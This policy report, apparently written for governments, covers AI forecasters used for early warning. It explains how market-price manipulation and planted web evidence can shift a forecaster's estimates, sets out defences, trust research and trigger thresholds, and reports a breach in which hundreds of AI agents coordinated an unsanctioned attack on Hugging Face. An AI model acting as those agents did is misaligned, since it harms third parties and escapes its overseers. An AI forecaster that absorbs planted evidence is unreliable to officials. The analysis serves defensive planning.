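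The CFTC bases its cases against insiders on a 2011 rule modelled on securities law. De Silva (2026), in *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet*, doubts that the rule is adequate. The agency's enforcement director has said that it will prosecute only people who trade on misappropriated information or pass it on, according to DeFi Rate's *CFTC Leaders Set Enforcement Priorities, Press Exchanges on Insider Trading and Manipulation*. Cases have depended on whether the trader breached a duty to the source of the information (Cornerstone Research, *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, 2026). An engineer who bets on an undisclosed AI escape would probably be breaking the law. A company that bets on its own plans may not be, since it has breached no duty to a source, although the rules against manipulation could still apply.

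Exchanges do much of the policing of prediction markets. Kalshi, a large US exchange, had already resolved two cases of insider trading and fraud on its platform when the CFTC issued an advisory about them in February 2026. From 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule for deciding whether contracts on subjects such as war, terrorism, unlawful acts and gaming serve the public interest. The rule will apply from 60 days after the agency publishes it, in February 2027 at the earliest (CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). In its proposal for the rule, the CFTC called contracts on terrorism, assassination and war highly likely to be contrary to the public interest (FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard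 for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*). Coups and AI-run attacks on utilities are unlawful acts, so American exchanges may struggle to offer contracts on the dangers a warning office cares about most. Under the proposal, a contract could trade until the CFTC ruled against it (KPMG's *Prediction Markets*).

Regulatory authority over prediction markets is also unsettled. States have been fighting the CFTC in court over whether they can regulate these markets' contracts as gambling, and in October the agency proposed rules to confirm its exclusive jurisdiction (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*).

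### How a false price reaches an AI forecast

Alexander considers it an advantage that AI forecasters, unlike traders, are not trying to win anyone's money. A forecaster that uses market prices loses part of that advantage.

Suppose an AI forecaster's own research gives a 10% chance of a wave of attacks on water utilities. It averages this with the market price in log-odds. If the market is also at 10%, the forecast is 10%, and an official who acts at 8% will act. Now the company pushes the price to 3%:

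(ln(0.10 / 0.90) + ln(0.03 / 0.97)) / 2 ≈ (−2.20 − 3.48) / 2 = −2.84

A log-odds of −2.84 is a probability of about 5.5%, so the official does nothing. The company did not need to push the price that low, because any price below about 6.4% brings the average under 8%.

The five-point push from the Manifold experiment would be enough, taking the price to 5% and the forecast to 7.1%. If the price then recovered as fast as the average Manifold market, the forecast would still be only 7.9% after a week, but would rise above 8% within a month. In the example market, a push that size costs the company about $13 on average.

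A short attack can also work if the forecaster happens to read the price during it. A program that checked Bush's price once a day, and did so when it was lowest on 15 October 2004, would have used a 10% chance of re-election in its forecast until the next day.

It is hard to know how much weight real systems give to market prices. Most entrants on the ForecastBench test do no better than they would by copying the market price, and Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from one of the top 30 entrants were within half a percentage point of it. Dominus points out that the entrant may have reached the same numbers independently.

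AI forecasters that copy prices also make manipulation last longer when they trade, because they behave like the simulated traders who learned only from the price. AI traders that do their own research make it end sooner. A person is unlikely to spend an evening on a market for an expected profit of $38, but the trade would be worthwhile for a program that can make a forecast for $1 to $8. Cheap, independent AI traders may therefore be the best protection for small markets.

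### Planted evidence

An attacker can also manipulate a forecast without touching the market, by publishing false news for the forecaster's search tool to find. Two tests give a rough idea of the danger, though neither involved forecasting. In March 2025 the news-rating company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a pro-Russian disinformation network about a third of the time when asked about its stories. In the 2024 PoisonedRAG experiment, researchers planted five false texts per question in a collection of millions, and language models gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. Models have improved since, and a good forecaster reads far more than five pages. Published tests of planted evidence on AI forecasters seem to be scarce, so a buyer should ask a supplier to run one.

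A false report can raise a forecast enough to trigger action even if the forecaster doesn't fully believe it. In the water regulator's case, a break-in at one utility should raise the estimate from 5% to 15%, and the regulator orders $100 million of emergency fixes if the estimate exceeds 10%. If a fake local news site reports a break-in and the forecaster gives the story a 60% chance of being true, the estimate rises to 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5%, or 11%, and the regulator orders the fixes.

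Evidence about obscure events is the easiest to fake. A search about one small utility may return only four pages, three of them written by the attacker, while a search about a Federal Reserve meeting returns thousands that the attacker did not write. False reassurance, such as a fake announcement that the utilities have finished installing the fixes, is also less likely than a false alarm to make someone call to check.

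### Defences and their costs

A warning office can have its AI forecaster work without market prices. This protects the forecast from manipulated prices but gives up real information, and plain language models did far worse on ForecastBench without market prices. It is better to run every question both with and without the price and show officials both results. If a forecast were 10% without the price and 5.5% with it, staff would know to look into that question. Running each question twice doubles the cost of forecasting.

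Several independent forecasters are harder to fool than one. If an attacker has a 20% chance of fooling each of five, and the attempts are independent, the chance of fooling at least three, and so controlling the median, is about 6%. If all five read the same planted page, the chance may be close to 20%. Systems from different companies with different search services are closer to independent, but they cost several times as much as a single system. The office should also combine the forecasts in a way that limits the effect of one manipulated result. For example, the mean of 10%, 10% and 3% is 7.7%, which would not trigger an alarm set at 8%, while the median of 10% would. A person should still look at the outlier, as with repeated runs of a single forecaster.

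Publishing the reasoning and sources behind each forecast lets outsiders spot a fake website or an odd price, but it also shows attackers which sources the forecaster trusts. If the office publishes its alarm level as well, attackers can work out how far they need to move the forecast. The office could give the full reasoning to a few outside reviewers immediately and publish it some months later, but this would catch fewer errors in time.

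Staff can also set alerts for large price moves that come from a few trades and have no news to explain them. Trading was about a hundred times heavier than normal in the two 2004 attacks. The median price of the past 24 hours would filter out an attack that lasts an hour, but it would also take about half a day to reflect real news.

A subtler drawback of these alerts is that a burst of unexplained buying in a quiet market looks the same whether it comes from a manipulator or from someone inside an AI company who knows about an incident that the public doesn't. An office that automatically discarded such moves would lose the earliest warning a market could give. Somebody has to find out who was trading, and on US exchanges the identity data due from January 2027 should make that easier, if the CFTC is willing to share what it learns.

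## Whether officials trust forecasts made by machines

Officials may ignore an accurate forecast, or act on a bad one because it came from a machine. Psychologists studied both mistakes long before AI forecasters existed, mostly with simple statistical formulas. There seem to be very few published experiments in which officials received a language model's forecasts, so a government thinking of buying an AI forecaster has to rely on the older studies and on what happened to earlier forecasting platforms.

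### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one cause of it in five experiments. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read about real past applicants, including their test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

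The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off each was. Another saw the model's errors, a third saw both their own errors and the model's, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer.

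Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. But people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who had not. This was true in all four experiments that compared these groups, including two on airline passenger numbers in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's practice forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model make small errors reliably lowered confidence in it, while seeing people make larger errors mostly left confidence in people unchanged.

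Early warnings are especially likely to provoke this reaction. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many dangers a 10% chance, about nine in ten will not happen, and an official may count each of those forecasts as a mistake.

However, lay people often start out trusting the machine. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured how much weight each person gave the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). When people predicted a song's place on the pop chart, the average weight was 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people. People also gave the algorithm more weight when judging whether one stranger would find another attractive. The 119 researchers who tried to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

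These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The alternative also mattered, as 88% chose the algorithm over another participant but only 66% chose it over their own judgement.

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 lay people with 70 people who worked in US national security, on forecasting questions such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals put little weight on advice, whatever its source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. Their reluctance to use advice is clearer than its effect on accuracy, because there were only three questions and the advice on one was badly wrong (12% for an event that happened).

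Even if officials trusted AI forecasts as much as the lay people did, a warning might not work. Suppose the water regulator thinks the chance of a wave of attacks is 2%, and a reliable AI forecaster puts it at 15%. A regulator who gave the forecast the lay people's weight of 0.37 would move to about 6.8%, still short of the 10% at which emergency fixes begin. Reaching 10% would take a weight of about 0.62.

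### The 11% and the 1%

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that people may trust forecasts more readily when they come from machines. When a person gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, critics object that nobody can know anything so precisely. If an AI gives 11%, he wrote, "people will eat it up", because they have learned from science fiction to expect machines to think that way. He added that people may suspect a machine less of political bias, and that a well-known AI product can build a reputation that a little-known superforecaster can't.

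The preferences of the lay people in Logg and colleagues' study support Alexander's view, but those of the security professionals don't. Alexander doubts that politicians will listen. Governments already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports, and he sees technically skilled people repeat false claims that they could quickly correct by asking an AI.

His own reaction was much like the professionals'. The two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance to a treaty that his movement had put its money and energy into. He decided that the question was not one AI forecasters are good at, and kept his hopes. He had a respectable reason, since AI specialists have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have. But he applied it after seeing the numbers, which he admitted was "a bad look", and he might not have objected to a forecast of 40%. An official can guard against this by writing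 down, before asking for a forecast, which kinds of question the forecaster can be trusted on.

### People who make security decisions

There is little evidence about real officials. Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that the events that matter in national security are rare, that officials seldom state probabilities outright, and that many of their most important judgements are secret. Researchers therefore often study students or the general public.

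In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received a suggestion from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. Among those who got the AI's suggestion, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. An official with a little experience of AI may therefore rely on it more than a novice or an expert would. Switching is sometimes right, however, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that people trusted the AI too much.

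Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey to test for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would show the right answer, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The advice was wrong in only about half the trials, and in those the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

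The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44–45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was the more common mistake. That conclusion is doubtful because, if about half the advice was correct, people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct suggestions. The count more likely includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The cadets paid attention to testing, which is a more useful result for a warning office. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was still being tested. For the public, the two figures were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' training may have made them better at judging when to trust the adviser, but the experiment can't show that. They were also students identifying aircraft for a little course credit, which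 is very different from a minister weighing a 6% chance of disaster.

### What governments did with forecasting platforms

From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded for points. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it. One official interviewed for the paper estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports in that time.

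The market closed because no agency would take responsibility for it. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped to launch it. IARPA decided that running a finished system was not its job, and the money ran out in 2020. A forecasting competition that IARPA funded from 2010 to 2015 produced the superforecasters and was more accurate than the market, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include its forecasts in a finished report.

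Analysts had some grounds for doubting the market. Samotin and colleagues say it was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but the evidence is less firm than their claim suggests. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so researchers had to ask readers to turn the words into percentages. When the same readers gave their own forecasts after reading the reports, they were slightly more accurate than the market.

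The three researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals, from regional analysts to a national security adviser, who knew about the platforms. Fifteen gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics. Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and some feared a permanent record of their own mistakes. Fourteen pointed to a lack of interest among decision-makers. One argued that most big foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the probability of an event is 20% or 40%. That is often true. For example, the water regulator, who acts at 10%, would order the fixes in both cases, but forecasts of 6% and 12% would lead to different decisions.

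Twelve interviewees said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. A former skeptic recalled, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." Only two mentioned a lack of transparency, and only two said the platforms were hard to use.

The low figure for transparency is easy to misread because the researchers had asked how to help new forecasting projects survive and then sorted the answers by cause. When they asked directly what should accompany a forecast in a report, most people wanted a description of its methods, and others wanted to know who had made it, how accurate past forecasts had been or what evidence supported it. Few officials may have got far enough with the platforms to be bothered by forecasts that came without reasons.

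Many interviewees thought that one senior supporter would solve much of the problem, because analysts would supply crowd forecasts if an important reader asked for them. Fifteen of the 25 also favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to comply only as a formality.

An AI forecaster would remove the difficulty of getting thousands of busy staff to take part. It would still need an office with a budget and a duty to run it, and analysts might still dislike having their judgments compared with its forecasts.

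In April 2020, the year the American market closed, the British government launched its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, as a forecasting tournament for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 people took part each month. Participants could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy.

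The best public example of its use is from October 2020, when answers to a question about Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought. This prompted others to look more closely, and the risk turned out to be real. Officials said the pandemic was taking up so much attention at the time that more distant problems were easy to miss. The forecasts gave analysts a reason to investigate, which requires much less trust than acting on a percentage.

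In February 2023, INFER (2023), the US government-backed programme that later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, announced that it and Cosmic Bazaar would ask their forecasters identical questions about science and technology and compare the results. In August 2024, the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd forecasting software for high-priority questions, so the British government still wanted such forecasts four years after Cosmic Bazaar's launch. Public accounts include the numbers of forecasters and forecasts, but not how often a minister changed a decision because of a forecast.

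### What earns trust

Giving written reasons with a forecast has the best support from people in the field. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees said readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it. In experimental research by Hood (2023), reported in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI adviser's recommendations were easier to explain. They said they relied more on those recommendations, but they did not. They may have become better at picking which advice to follow. Letting them choose how much explanation they received also improved their accuracy, whatever level they chose, and made them dislike the AI less.

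The reasons given for a forecast are most useful when they contain facts a reader can check. When two AI forecasters gave a probability near 100% that a senior military leader had entered an election campaign, anyone could look up the candidate's filing. An explanation that only sounds sensible is much weaker evidence, because a language model can write one for a forecast of 5% or 15%. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests explanations that are too simple or too demanding can even increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

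The sceptical officials asked for a track record, and the cadets responded to a description of testing. But the people in the admissions experiment were put off by the track record they saw, perhaps because they watched the errors one by one. Those experiments did not test whether a summary, such as the forecaster's average score beside the official's own over fifty questions, would put people off less. An agency could easily try this by having an official write down a probability before seeing the AI's, then having staff score both. The questions should come from the official's own work, since a minister who handles water policy has little reason to care how well a program predicts vehicle deliveries. The record will be too short to show how well the AI forecasts rare disasters, so the official needs to be told that it covers only more frequent events.

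People are more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they can modify them, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three experiments in which people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, with money at stake. The paper also cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors.

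Human changes often make the forecast worse, so limiting them is sensible. But a limit set in percentage points can be too loose when probabilities are small. Lowering a forecast by two points hardly matters at 50%, but it takes 11% to 9%, and the water regulator's fixes never start. A limit on how far the odds can change would work better. If officials could change the odds by at most a tenth, 11% could fall only to about 10%. The office should also keep the original figure next to the adjusted one, and record who changed it and why for the next official.

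Of the four, putting human forecasters alongside the machine has the least evidence behind it. Alexander found it reassuring that a human superforecaster's answer about colds was close to the two AI answers. But lay people in Logg and colleagues' study gave less weight to advice from people than to advice from an algorithm, and professionals discounted both. A second opinion from a person is mainly useful for catching errors, and only if that person has not already seen the machine's forecast.

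Officials may gain more from making forecasts themselves than from asking a machine for them. Harford compares asking a machine for a forecast to asking it for an essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who asked has not done the thinking. He cites research by Tetlock and colleagues, which found that forecasting tournaments tend to reduce participants' political polarisation. An official who has forecast thirty questions also learns how it feels when something they gave a 10% chance happens. A British-style tournament that included an AI forecaster would give officials that experience and a fair comparison with the AI.

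Even when a forecast comes with reasons and a track record, an official still has to work out what to do. The Swift Centre, which employs professional forecasters, has launched a competition to turn its AI forecasts into options for particular decision-makers.

### Trusting too much

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI come from the way people use it and sometimes over-rely on it, though much writing on the subject concentrates on the machine. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, as some of the cadets did, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

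Errors of omission are the greater danger for a warning office, because false reassurance is harder to correct than a false alarm. After a 1% forecast, nobody may ever check whether the program missed a crucial document. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error, because participants could change their answers only after receiving a suggestion.

Better forecasters can make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. For example, an office might receive 200 forecasts a year, four of which contain a serious mistake. If staff check half of the forecasts, two mistakes get through on average. If the forecaster makes half as many mistakes the next year, but staff have grown confident and check only one forecast in twenty,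 an average of 1.9 mistakes get through, almost as many as before.

Refusing to use AI also carries risks. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a British study by Hughes, Carter and colleagues, warns that analysts who don't use AI may miss patterns in the data and so breach their own standard of comprehensive coverage. It also finds that AI adds to the uncertainty already present in intelligence work.

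Research on automation bias supports designs that make people verify a machine's output themselves. The simplest is to ask officials for their own estimate before they see the AI's. Another could be adapted from airport security, where some screening systems add images of fake weapons to X-rays of bags to see whether staff notice. A warning office could include a few deliberately faulty forecasts, with a misread deadline or an invented source, among those its reviewers check each day and count how many they catch. It would have to remove the faulty forecasts before they reached anyone with the power to act.

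Tests of this kind could teach reviewers to doubt every forecast, which can also be harmful. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The pile should therefore also include correct forecasts that look surprising, and the office should count how often reviewers reject them.

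## Setting triggers so that a warning leads to action

An official who trusts a forecast may still do nothing about it. Acting costs money and loses goodwill now, and most of the dangers officials hear about never happen. Agreeing on a trigger in advance lets officials make the decision while things are calmer.

### Why officials ignore warnings they believe

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst intelligence failures most often start with the leaders who receive the analysis, sometimes with the analysts, and seldom with the people who collect the information. He doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would prevent many surprises, partly because a more sensitive warning system also raises more false alarms.

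In spring 1973, Israel mobilised troops because Egypt seemed ready to attack, but no attack came. After this false alarm, when Egyptian forces massed again in the autumn, Israeli leaders put off full mobilisation until the morning of 6 October, the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. Whether it works depends on who gives it, what they say, and how receptive the listener is at that moment. An AI forecast that gives only a probability of 6% is weak on these terms, because it makes no recommendation and comes from a source with no standing with the people it is meant to persuade. Meyer, De Franco and Otto also caution that hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were.

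Leaders sometimes don't act on a warning because preparing looks too expensive. The United States warned for months that Russia would invade Ukraine, which it did on 24 February 2022. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that the company Rhombus Power also reportedly used AI to predict the invasion. In August 2022, President Zelensky told the Washington Post that openly warning the public would have cost Ukraine's economy $7 billion a month.

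In other cases nobody has the job of acting first. From late 2010, famine monitors warned that drought was pushing southern Somalia towards disaster. Donors gave on a large scale only after the United Nations declared a famine on 20 July 2011, and about 258,000 people died. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the area and barred many aid agencies, and American agencies feared prosecution if aid reached the group, so each donor had a reason to wait for the others.

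Leaders may also prefer not to know. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Easterly's article in the Oman Observer lists the 2008 financial crisis among other ignored warnings. Many of the people best placed to see that mortgage standards were falling earned money from the mortgages.

On 31 December 2019, Taiwan's health officials read online reports of an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan and began inspecting passengers on flights from there the same day. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month later, and many Western governments took no strong measures until March. Taiwan recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020. It is an island that had been through the SARS outbreak of 2003, so its success doesn't prove that early inspections would have saved other countries. But inspecting a few flights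 took little effort, so officials did not have to believe that a pandemic was likely before they started.

### The probability at which a step pays

Suppose a step costs C, and officials pay that whether or not the danger arrives. If it does arrive, it causes a loss L, and the step removes a fraction e of that loss. With p as the probability of the danger:

Expected cost of doing nothing = pL

Expected cost of taking the step = C + p(1 − e)L

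The step is the cheaper choice when

p > C / (eL)

With C = 1, L = 50 and e = 0.5, the threshold is 1/25, or 4%. Waiting until the danger is more likely than not makes sense only if the step costs at least half the loss it would prevent.

Many alarms at so low a threshold will be false. If false alarms also cost trust, the rule can include that. Let F be the extra cost of acting when nothing happens:

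p > (C + F) / (eL + F)

With F = 1, which adds as much again as the step itself, the threshold in the example rises from 4% to 7.7%, still far below the certainty that officials often want.

The rule works badly in two situations. If better evidence will arrive soon and the step would still work later, it can be right to wait even when the probability is above the threshold. And if the possible loss is enormous, almost any step passes the rule. A $1 billion programme that removes 1% of a $100 trillion loss is worth taking if the probability of that loss is 0.1%, and no forecaster has a track record that supports estimates that low. For dangers of that size, the argument should be mainly about e, the share of the risk that the step removes, because an engineer can examine whether a step would remove 1% of the risk.

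Low thresholds are easier to accept when the first steps are small. The water regulator from earlier sections has only one option, the emergency fixes, and so does nothing at the usual estimate of 5%. A ladder adds two cheaper steps that prevent part of the same $1 billion of damage (the numbers are invented):

| Step | Cost | Further damage prevented if attacks come | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
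| List the exposed utilities, test the fix and sign up installers | $1 million | $50 million | 2% |
| Staff control rooms day and night, and cut remote access to the most exposed systems | $15 million | $250 million | 6% |
| Install the fixes everywhere | $100 million | $700 million | 14% |

The regulator now takes the first step at an estimate of 5%. A break-in at one utility raises the estimate to 15%, which triggers the other two steps.

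The threshold for the fixes has risen from 10% to 14% because the cheaper steps already prevent $300 million of the damage. The higher threshold applies only if the regulator has already taken those steps. If the estimate jumped from 1% to 13% overnight, the fixes alone would cost $100 million, while the two smaller steps would cost $16 million and leave an expected loss of $91 million, for a total of $107 million. The regulator should then go straight to the fixes, so the written plan has to cover cases where an estimate jumps past a trigger before the regulator has acted on it.

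A ladder also makes forecast errors less expensive. If the forecaster gives 5% when the true chance is 2.5%, the first step still covers its cost. But a regulator who bought the fixes at a forecast of 10% when the true chance was 5% would lose $50 million on average.

Agreeing on the ladder beforehand also saves time. In the earlier example, where a warning arrives 30 days before the attacks, the utilities would have 25 days for the work instead of 15, because officials would no longer spend ten days deciding.

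### Forecasts and observed signs

A trigger can depend on a forecast or on something that people can see, such as a test result or a break-in.

| | Forecast trigger | Observed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The chance of a wave of attacks passes 6% | A model completes a simulated attack on a utility unaided |
| Catches | Dangers that have not yet shown themselves, and many weak signs that add up | Abilities and incidents that nobody predicted |
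| Misses | Dangers that nobody asked about | Dangers whose first visible sign is the disaster |
| Ways to evade it | Plant evidence, push a market price, reword the question, change supplier | Skip the test, run a weak version of it, define the sign too narrowly |

Observed triggers are harder to dispute, and AI companies already use them. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). This arrangement is weak because the company ran the test, judged the result and chose the response. A cautious regulator would treat a missing or late test as a failed one, so that no company gains by skipping or delaying a test.

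The Hugging Face breach shows that how early a trigger goes off depends on who is watching for the warning sign, and where. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. A trigger for agents coordinating without instructions would have gone off, but only if someone was monitoring the board. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so a trigger that relied on the developer would have gone off later than one that relied on the victim.

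AI forecasts vary from run to run, so a trigger based on them can go off by accident. Suppose random variation has a 2% chance of pushing any one day's forecast over the threshold, independently of other days. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one accidental alarm is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Requiring two days in a row above the threshold cuts that chance to about 1%, but a real alarm comes a day later. The step should also end at a lower forecast than the one that started it, say 4% for a step that begins at 6%. Otherwise utilities would cut and restore remote access every few days.

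Forecasts and observed evidence, such as test results, work well as triggers in sequence. A forecast of 2% is a good reason to order a test of a product, and the test result can then justify a restriction that the forecast alone would only weakly support. For a step that is expensive and hard to undo, a government could require both triggers. A danger with no early visible sign would never meet that condition, so the government would have to decide whether a very high forecast is enough on its own.

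### Aid that arrives before the flood

Having learned from failures like Somalia's, some humanitarian agencies now release money on a forecast instead of waiting for evidence of damage. In Bangladesh, the UN's emergency fund and its partners agreed in advance which flood forecasts would trigger aid, which agencies would act and how much money each would get. Agencies get ready after a forecast about ten days ahead of the flood, and distribute aid after a firmer one about five days ahead. In July 2020 the forecasts reached the agreed levels, and the fund released about $5.2 million before the flood peaked.

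Part of the aid was given as cash, about $53 per household. Ashley Pople and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), found that households that received the cash were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than households the programme had not managed to reach. The two groups may have differed in other ways.

A warning office for AI could copy most of this. The money is in place beforehand, and agencies know their tasks. The forecast comes from flood experts, so neither the donors nor the agencies can adjust it to suit themselves. The trigger has two stages, and a less certain forecast sets off only preparation.

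The calibration is harder to copy. The Bangladesh trigger was set for a flood expected about once in five years, and decades of river records show how often the forecasts have been right. Nobody has such records for AI-run attacks. Attackers can also read the forecast and wait until the responders leave. An AI version would therefore do best to start with frequent, countable events, such as break-ins by AI agents, and to spend its early money on cheap steps while the record builds up.

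### Who can raise an alarm about AI

A trigger needs a legal or political channel behind it. Four exist or are on the table:

| Channel | Who may raise an alarm | Who must answer | How fast | Would a probability count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | A majority of its 60 experts | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | Perhaps, as one reason among others, for a named model |
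| California's SB 53 | Developers must report; the public may | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; the office has no deadline | No, because an incident must have happened |
| US voluntary framework | Government testers with early access | Nobody | Up to 30 days of access before release | No published criteria |
| Manchester Compact | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

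The EU's AI Act sets out the clearest right to raise an alarm. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to support the alert, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to open an inquiry, take other measures or close the alert. If it asks for more information first, the two weeks start when it receives that information.

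"Reason to suspect" is a modest standard, and the article doesn't rule out a probability as grounds for suspicion. But an alert has to give the relevant facts and a contact at the model's provider. A forecast that a particular model has a 5% chance of causing a large cyberattack, with the evidence behind it, might qualify. A forecast that some AI system will attack water utilities by 2028 would not, because it isn't about a particular model. At least one panel member, Daniel Paleka, could judge such forecasts, since he has published tests of AI forecasters.

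The channel has been slow in practice. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August, to cover the year before it gained full powers of investigation (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, 2025). It appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, two months before that year ended (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

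The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether the incidents had affected the EU. The Commission's accounts of these meetings mention no qualified alert. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. Even if they do, the Commission may face a dispute about its authority, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) describes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

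California's law has firmer deadlines and a much narrower trigger. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Large developers risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, O'Melveny notes. But according to a California Assembly analysis, the definition mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the case of a catastrophe.

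At a hearing on 10 August, a California emergency official said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered mandatory reporting in California, New York or Illinois. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, SB 53, blamed its failure to cover the breach on the decision to replace his broader bill with a narrower one (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

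The law's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that reviews its test records once a year can report a ten-month-old incident on time. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. A victim that spots an intrusion before the developer does, as Hugging Face did, can report it but has no right to an answer.

Employees could fill some of the gap. CalMatters (2025) describes protections for whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer outside the safety team who sees something alarming may not qualify.

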